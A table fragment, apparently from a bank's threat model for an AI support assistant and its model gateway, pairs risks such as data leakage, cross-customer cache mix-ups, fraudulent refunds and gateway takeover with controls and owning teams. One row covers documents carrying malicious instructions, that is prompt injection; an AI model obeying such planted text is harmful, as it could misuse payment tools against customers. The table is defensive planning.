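| The gateway log keeps the original request | Log only metadata or filtered text | Restricted access and short retention | Gateway team |
| A search query takes the number to an embedding provider | Remove it before the search | Run the embedding model inside the bank | Search team |
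| The prompt contains another customer's record | Make permission a condition of the search | Check each result before building the prompt | Search team |
| A saved answer goes to the wrong customer | Keep a separate cache for each customer | Keep personal data out of the cache | Support assistant team |
| The assistant requests a wrong or fraudulent refund | Check the account, charge and amount in the payment system | Staff approval above a set amount | Payments team |
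| A document contains malicious instructions | Remove access to sensitive tools after the model reads outside text | Prompt-injection detector | Support assistant team |
| A developer replays a conversation with a personal key | Remove card numbers from exported data | Block direct connections to providers | Developer tools team |
| A provider or reseller keeps or leaks prompts | Deal directly with a provider under a zero-retention contract | Plant test card numbers and watch for their use | Supplier risk team |
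| An attacker takes over the gateway | Restrict its outgoing connections and wait before installing new releases | Separate gateways for the most sensitive applications | Gateway team |
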